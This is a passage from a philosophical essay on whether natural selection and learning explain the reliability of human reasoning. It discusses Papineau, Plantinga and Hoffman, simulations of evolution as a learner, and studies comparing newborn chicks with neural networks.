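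Wald and Smith agree that people evolved to reason together but think the benefit was knowledge rather than persuasion. They compare reasoning to wolves hunting in packs. Each wolf gets more food by hunting with others, and each person gets more accurate beliefs for less effort by reasoning with others. Members of a group can explore different arguments and catch each other's mistakes, which matters because one early error can spoil a long chain of reasoning. Wald and Smith also argue that early humans would have had few occasions to reason in the way Mercier and Sperber describe, and many to think together. They admit that such claims about the distant past are hard to establish.

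Argument might help explain why humans can reason about so many subjects, because a speaker can argue about anything. A listener who could assess only arguments about predators would be easy to mislead about everything else. But the theory does not fully explain why human reasoning is reliable. Speakers gain from arguments that sound convincing, whether or not they are valid. Only listeners have a reason to care about the difference, and only when believing something false would harm them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the most persuasive argument to be valid on questions where mistakes had no practical consequences for our ancestors.

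### Reliability as something people pursue

In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, the philosopher David Papineau accepts that people's natural ways of thinking are often poor. One of his examples is a test for a cancer that 1% of people have. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of people without the disease. Out of 1,000 people, the 10 with the cancer would test positive, and so would 99 of the 990 without it. The chance of cancer after a positive result is therefore 10 in 109, or about 9%, yet many people think that cancer is very likely. This raises the question of how people who often reason poorly managed to send a man to the moon.

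He answers that people can notice that their guesses are unreliable, work out better methods and train themselves to use them. The two abilities that make this possible evolved for other reasons or alongside other abilities.

Understanding other minds includes recognising that someone can have a false belief. By about the age of four, children can follow a story in which Sally puts her sweets in a basket and her mother moves them to a drawer while she is away. They know that Sally will look in the basket. Anyone who understands this can distinguish true beliefs from false ones, and so can want to avoid having false beliefs.

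The other is means-end reasoning, which Papineau defines as combining general facts to choose an action. An animal might have learned to shake trees for fruit and, separately, to throw things at bears. Without means-end reasoning, it could never work out that it should shake a tree when a bear is nearby and it has nothing to throw. Once people could reason in this way and had the idea of truth, they could ask which methods lead to true beliefs. The results include written records, arithmetic, bookkeeping and court procedures.

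The older ways of thinking remain. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after one has measured them. Similarly, the cancer still seems likely after one has calculated the probability. Whether people act on the quick answer or the careful one depends on how much time they have.

Theoretical rationality, the ability to form accurate beliefs, could thus have arisen as a by-product. Papineau adds that selection may have strengthened it later. Our ancestors might not have realised that true beliefs generally help people get what they want, just as animals do not need to know that sex leads to offspring. Genes that made people want truth for its own sake would then have spread, especially where others in the group already set an example. The evidence is only suggestive. For example, people investigate the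 origin of the universe although the answer has no obvious use, but culture could also explain that.

This account explains far more of what people can now do than specialised mechanisms could alone. But it does not replace Schechter's account, because working out that a tree will supply something to throw already requires reasoning through a chain of conditionals. People with thoroughly bad rules of inference could not use them to find better ones. Papineau shows how people with a modest competence can improve it by checking one method's results against another's, but the initial competence still needs a separate explanation.

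### The sceptics

Alvin Plantinga argues that if naturalism and evolution are both true, our minds are probably unreliable. Naturalism is roughly the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. Selection acts on behaviour, and Plantinga doubts that a naturalist can explain how the content of a belief, meaning how it represents the world, helps to cause behaviour. If content makes no difference to behaviour, selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones.

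The best reply is that people use the same belief in many different plans. Someone who wants to meet a tiger, and who believes that running away from it is the way to do so, will survive the encounter. But if they also believe that running away from water is the way to reach it, they will die of thirst. A false belief combined with a strange desire can produce useful behaviour in one situation, but it is unlikely to keep doing so as the person combines it with other beliefs. This reply assumes that the content of beliefs affects behaviour. Naturalists have several theories of how it could, none generally accepted, so Plantinga's argument identifies an unsolved problem but does not show that it is insoluble.

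The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that even our senses did not evolve to show us the world as it is. In simulations, creatures that perceive only how useful something is can drive out creatures that perceive how much of it there is. Suppose 50 units of salt are ideal, 5 are too few and 95 too many, and a creature can see only two colours. If the colours mean "less than 50" and "more than 50", it cannot tell 45 from 5. A creature whose colours mean "near 50" and "far from 50" can, so it is better at choosing a healthy amount of salt.

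The advantage depends on having a single fixed need. A creature that uses salt both for eating and for preserving meat needs different amounts for each, so it may do better to perceive the amount itself. The argument also concerns perception rather than inference. If one colour means "near 50", a valid rule still leads from true beliefs about that colour to other true beliefs. Hoffman also relies on mathematics and logic to draw conclusions from the simulations, so the argument would undermine itself if it cast doubt on all human reasoning.

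Thomas Nagel objects that theories of the cosmos and of subatomic particles take us very far from the circumstances in which our ancestors' thinking affected their survival and reproduction. He asks why an ability selected in those circumstances should be reliable so far outside them.

### Number theory and quantum physics

There is a good answer to Nagel in the case of deduction. A valid rule works because of the form of the statements, so it works for statements about electrons even if natural selection never favoured reasoning about them. But deduction only carries truth from premises to conclusions, and neither mathematics nor physics consists only of deduction.

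The proof that there is no largest prime number uses ordinary steps of inference to show that the product of any finite list of primes, plus 1, has a prime factor that is not on the list. But the proof also relies on the premise that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. This premise is about infinitely many numbers, and our ancestors never had to deal with infinitely many of anything. Field similarly objects to evolutionary explanations of mathematics because only a small part of mathematics is tested against the world. Good rules of deduction would explain why mathematicians derive the right theorems from their assumptions, but not why they choose good assumptions.

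The gap is wider in physics. Many different laws fit any finite set of measurements, and deduction alone cannot show which is correct. Physicists have also had to form concepts unlike anything people can see or touch. Papineau says that modern science also needed, among other things, distrust of authority, the use of mathematics and the expectation that simple laws lie behind appearances. The ability to reason validly about predators would not have given people any of these.

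Selection has also had too little time to add much. Papineau dates the notion of probability, on which quantum physics depends, to 1654, roughly fifteen generations ago. Even if we regard evolution as a slow learning process, nothing it learned from corresponded to an electron. Selection can plausibly explain why people have some valid general rules, and perhaps why they want the truth. But the premises, concepts and methods needed to apply those rules to number theory and quantum physics are too recent for selection to explain, so people must have acquired them in some other way.

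## Whether learning supplies what selection leaves unexplained

Saying that people learned number theory and quantum physics does not explain why learning is reliable on subjects so far from ancestral life. One proposal is that natural selection did not have to prepare humans for each subject, because it made them good at learning in general:

1. Natural selection produced animals that learn from experience instead of relying on a fixed response to each situation.
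2. A learner whose inductive bias suits its environment finds structure that also holds outside its experience.
3. Human reasoning therefore extends to problems that played no part in its evolution.

The blog post *But We Adapt -- And More Than Adapt* argues informally that a snake or a fruit fly emerges ready for its tasks, while humans take years to mature because they need training. It also raises the objection that hunting and gathering would seem to require much less learning ability than humans have, and that brains use a lot of energy. It answers that humans competed with one another, so learning slightly better than one's rivals was always an advantage. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence for it.

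Nobody disputes that humans learn a great deal, though researchers disagree about how much of an animal's ability is innate. There is also good evidence that some learners, such as the parity network, generalise beyond their training data. The conclusion that learning supplies what selection leaves unexplained has the least support, because it requires that a bias suited to our ancestors' lives also suits learning about prime numbers and electrons.

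### Evolution as a learner

Natural selection favours whatever helps an organism in its present environment, so it is puzzling that evolution could prepare organisms for new ones. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) treats this as the same problem a network faces in generalising from its training data.

They simulated gene networks, in which genes raise or lower each other's activity, so the connections determine which traits tend to appear together. The simulated organisms resembled insects with four parts, such as front wings and antennae, and each part had two useful forms. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which Kouvaris and colleagues reduced to eight by leaving out each combination's exact opposite. Evolution took place in three alternating environments, each favouring one of the eight. An organism's fitness was

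b − λc

where b measures how closely it matched the current target, c is the cost of its connections, and λ sets how much that cost matters. Afterwards, the researchers fixed the connections, started development from random gene activity, and recorded which forms appeared.

| Conditions | Forms that appeared |
|---|---|
| New environment every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
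| New environment every 4,000,000 generations | Only the first target |
| New environment every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three new forms |
| Every 20,000 generations, with noisy targets | New forms more often, but not all eight |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost on squared connection strengths | New forms more often, but not all eight |
| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost on absolute connection strengths | All eight |

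Without noise or penalties, the population overfitted. Its match to the three past targets kept improving, but its match to all eight forms improved at first and then got worse. Noise delayed this decline, and the penalty on squared strengths prevented it. With the penalty on absolute strengths, the error on all eight forms fell to zero, unless the penalty was so high that the network learned nothing.

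These costs correspond to two standard regularisers in machine learning, L1 for absolute strength and L2 for squared strength. An example shows why L1 worked better. Write the two forms of each part as +1 and −1. Over three environments, the product of two unrelated parts might be +1, +1 and −1, which averages 1/3, so the parts seem linked when they are not. Traits within the same part always go together, so their product averages 1. If the connections have these strengths, an L1 cost that reduces each by 0.4 leaves the real link at 0.6 and removes the false one. An L2 cost shrinks both in proportion, so the false link survives.

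The simulation shows that selection can prepare organisms for new environments without foresight. But a bias against connections suited this problem because the four parts varied independently. If front and back wings had to match, the same bias might remove a useful connection. Kouvaris and colleagues accept that a bias has to suit the problem.

### Simplicity without a cost

An explicit cost on complexity may not be necessary. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, start from the replicator equation, a basic model of selection:

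xᵢ′ = xᵢfᵢ / (sum of xⱼfⱼ over all types j)

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the population, fᵢ is its fitness, and xᵢ′ is its share in the next generation. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the probability of a hypothesis in place of the share and the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis in place of fitness. If two types each make up half the population and have fitness 0.9 and 0.6, their next shares are 60% and 40%. If two hypotheses are equally probable and the evidence has probability 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other, their updated probabilities are also 60% and 40%.

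In Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations, each type was a rule that turned environmental cues, such as temperature, into traits. A rule's complexity was its number of adjustable parameters. They created 2,000 random rules at each level of complexity and added noise to the ideal response. In any one generation, the fittest rule usually came from the most complex level. But it had often fitted the noise, so its fitness tended to fall in the next generation. Over 1,000 generations, the winning level usually had as many parameters as the ideal rule.

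A level's fitness is its best rule's fitness multiplied by an Occam factor, which is that rule's share of the level before selection divided by its share afterwards. If the best rule has a fitness of 0.9 and its share rises from 1% to 1.5%, the factor is 0.67 and the level's fitness is 0.6. Complex levels have low factors because a different rule is best in each generation and has to grow from a small share.

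When the ideal rule changed often, simpler levels won because the best complex rules had no time to spread. The winning level matched the environment closely for simple kinds of rule, but only roughly for small neural networks. The model has no mutation, so it explains which types selection keeps but not how new ones arise.

Development might favour simple forms even before selection acts. If random genes are treated like random weights, and body forms like the functions those weights produce, the bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived implies that forms needing long descriptions should seldom appear. Researchers would still have to sample genotypes to show that simple forms are common. The bound also gives no reason to think that simple forms are useful.

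These results make it plausible that evolution could produce biases that work in new environments. But they concern simulated traits and are not direct evidence about how human brains learn.

### Innate structure and the genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that much of what animals can do is innate, and that the genome is too small to specify a brain in detail. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) summarise the second point in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, where they say that the human genome has no room for a list of every neuron's position and connections. The genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold about six billion bits. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, and it takes 36 bits to say which neuron each one leads to, a full list would take about 600,000 times as many bits.

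The genome can therefore contain only compressed instructions for growing a brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. Like a penalty on connections, this limit should favour instructions that apply widely. But it does not determine whether the instructions produce knowledge of the world or only a good way of learning about it.

Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60° on a screen. In the second week, Wood showed each chick this object from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, alongside an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object even when they saw it from new angles. Wood concluded that newborn brains have built-in machinery for recognising objects from different viewpoints.

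Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether learning could explain the result instead. They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around inside them, and trained networks on only those images, without labels. They then froze the weights and trained linear probes to tell the two objects apart, testing each probe on viewpoints that probe had not been trained on, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

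| Network | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from the order of images | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network did well before training because all three networks are convolutional. They group neighbouring pixels and apply the same detectors across the whole image, and a network with more layers repeats these steps more times. Transformers lack this built-in structure but still learned the task, though somewhat less well. The networks that learned from the order of images mostly had trouble with the same viewpoints that the chicks did.

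The networks and the chicks are less similar than the table suggests. The probes received labels and had images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, while the chicks had no labels and knew only one object from one range. Pandey and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which a decoder trained only on the first object reconstructed images of both. The errors were larger for the unfamiliar object in four of five networks. Those networks recognised something, but they did not necessarily match the chicks, because even a small difference would be statistically clear with thousands of test images.

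Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now conclude that the innate part is a general ability to learn from how things change over time. Their results show that the task does not require innate knowledge of objects, but chicks might still have some. Chicks may also learn before hatching, from spontaneous waves of activity in their eyes. Their urge to stay near the first object they see is presumably innate, but the networks did not need it because the researchers chose their training data.

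This conclusion is compatible with Zador's argument, because a learning rule and a rough wiring plan take up far less of the genome than a catalogue of shapes. The experiment tested only one skill, and Pandey and colleagues regard the result as support for direct fit, since the networks learned from many overlapping views. The result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning in unfamiliar domains.

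### Networks without an evolutionary past

Neither these object-recognition networks nor the networks that learned parity and modular addition had ancestors that were selected for survival. If they can still generalise beyond their experience, such selection is not necessary for generalisation.

Of these networks, large language models come closest to human reasoning, but they are weak evidence for this claim because they learn from human writing. The people who wrote that text had been shaped by evolution and had already worked out which arguments are valid, so a language model that reasons well may owe much of its reliability to them. The parity network and the chick networks avoid this problem, but tracking whether the number of ones is odd or even, or recognising an object, is much simpler than reasoning about electrons.

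Kaznatcheev and Kording add that networks do have an evolutionary past, because researchers selected their designs. They treat the papers at each year's main machine-learning conferences as a population. The algorithms vary, new papers copy features from earlier ones, and some features spread while others disappear. A network therefore benefits from both its training data and decades of research into which designs work. They argue that this history gave networks biases that suit the actual world, which the no-free-lunch theorem requires. They admit their account is not yet quantitative.

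The history of how networks were designed matters, but researchers selected designs for accuracy and ease of training rather than for survival. The networks therefore still show that survival has no special role, but not that generalisation can happen without any selection. NEAT, an algorithm that evolves network architectures automatically, would remove the human designers but replace their selection with another kind.

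It is hard to say how much knowledge this selection supplies. Picking the best of a million random designs conveys at most about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. But as Kaznatcheev and Kording emphasise, researchers do not draw designs at random. They can build in what they already know, for example that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image.

The chick networks roughly show how much the design contributes. The 34-layer network's final accuracy was 30 percentage points above chance, and the architecture alone accounted for 26 of those points. In the 4-layer network, it accounted for fewer than 3 of 27. Networks with little built-in knowledge can therefore learn a lot, at least on this task. But researchers also chose the learning rule, and untrained accuracy does not measure how much that choice contributed.

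### Why the bias fits the world

The proposal attributes human reliability to a bias that fits the world, so it has to explain why the bias fits. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) argues that the laws of physics give the world regularities and that brain circuits are tuned to them. For example, images of the world consist mostly of smooth surfaces with sharp boundaries. The visual cortex processes surfaces and outlines in partly separate columns, and people can recognise a rainbow-coloured banana the first time they see one.

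If evolution tuned these circuits, evolution must itself have had a suitable bias, and the same question arises about that bias. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a bias requires earlier evolution in the same environment. The study simulated organisms with 100 genes and 100 traits, whose fitness depended on how the traits interacted. When each gene controlled a single trait, evolution became stuck on mediocre forms and never found either of the two best ones in 1,000 attempts. When the organisms had a gene network that had already evolved for a long time in this environment, evolution reached one of the two best forms from all 1,000 starting points.

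This worked because the mediocre forms shared features with the best ones. Kounios and colleagues point out that one can also construct a random environment in which fit forms have nothing in common. In that environment, past selection would provide no useful information about better forms.

The regress therefore ends with the world having regularities simple enough to learn. Lin and colleagues give physical reasons, such as the locality of most interactions, that describe these regularities but do not explain why the laws of physics are that way. One reply is that no one could have evolved to ask the question in a world without some regularity, which makes it unsurprising that ours has some.

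But evolution needed regularities only in the parts of the world that affected our ancestors, and those regularities don't guarantee that atoms follow laws humans can discover. George and colleagues likewise expect the brain to be efficient only at certain kinds of problem, and at others where the same principles apply with the help of new sensors.

The history of physics suggests that the initial fit does not have to be close. For most of history, people had no accurate theory of matter, and quantum mechanics still conflicts with many human intuitions. Physicists accepted it because of experiments, so evidence overcame an unsuitable bias. Like machine learning, physics also accumulates the results of selection, since researchers build on theories that pass tests and abandon many that fail. But physicists can only test theories that somebody has thought of, so learning explains how they corrected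 their theories better than it explains how they came up with good ones.

### Necessary truths

Logic and mathematics are a harder case because a bias that fits this world's physical regularities does not obviously explain reliability about what is true in every possible world. Schechter argued that selection could explain this reliability because the simplest useful rules happen to be valid in all of them.

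Learning can provide a similar explanation. Whatever holds in every possible world also holds in this one, so experience never contains a real counterexample to a valid rule. For example, anyone who carefully counts three pebbles and four more will always get seven. Experience does contain counterexamples to invalid rules, as when someone infers rain from wet grass but it has not rained. A learner that drops rules when they fail will therefore tend to keep valid ones, partly because they are valid, so its success is not an accident.

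Learning does not always depend on reasoning, so a learner may be able to learn logic without already using it to recognise that a rule has failed. For example, a network trained by gradient descent learned modular addition without having to infer anything from its errors. However, its training answers came from people who already knew arithmetic. With the pebbles, the answers come from the world, but only for small numbers.

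Learning from examples is also less reliable in mathematics than this suggests. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A learner that prefers simple rules might conclude that it always does, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. No number of successful cases can rule out a later failure, so mathematicians require proofs, which combine rules of deduction with premises about all numbers. Evidence from small numbers and a preference for simple rules might explain why people accept such premises, but they don't guarantee that the premises are true.

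Experience also does not show which truths are necessary. A learner would have the same evidence for an exceptionless law of physics as for a law of logic. For about two thousand years, most mathematicians thought that Euclid's geometry was necessarily true of physical space. It fits measurements on a human scale almost perfectly, but according to general relativity, space near massive objects departs from it. Euclid's theorems do follow from his axioms, but mathematicians mistook the axioms for necessary truths about space because the axioms fitted everything that people had been able to measure.
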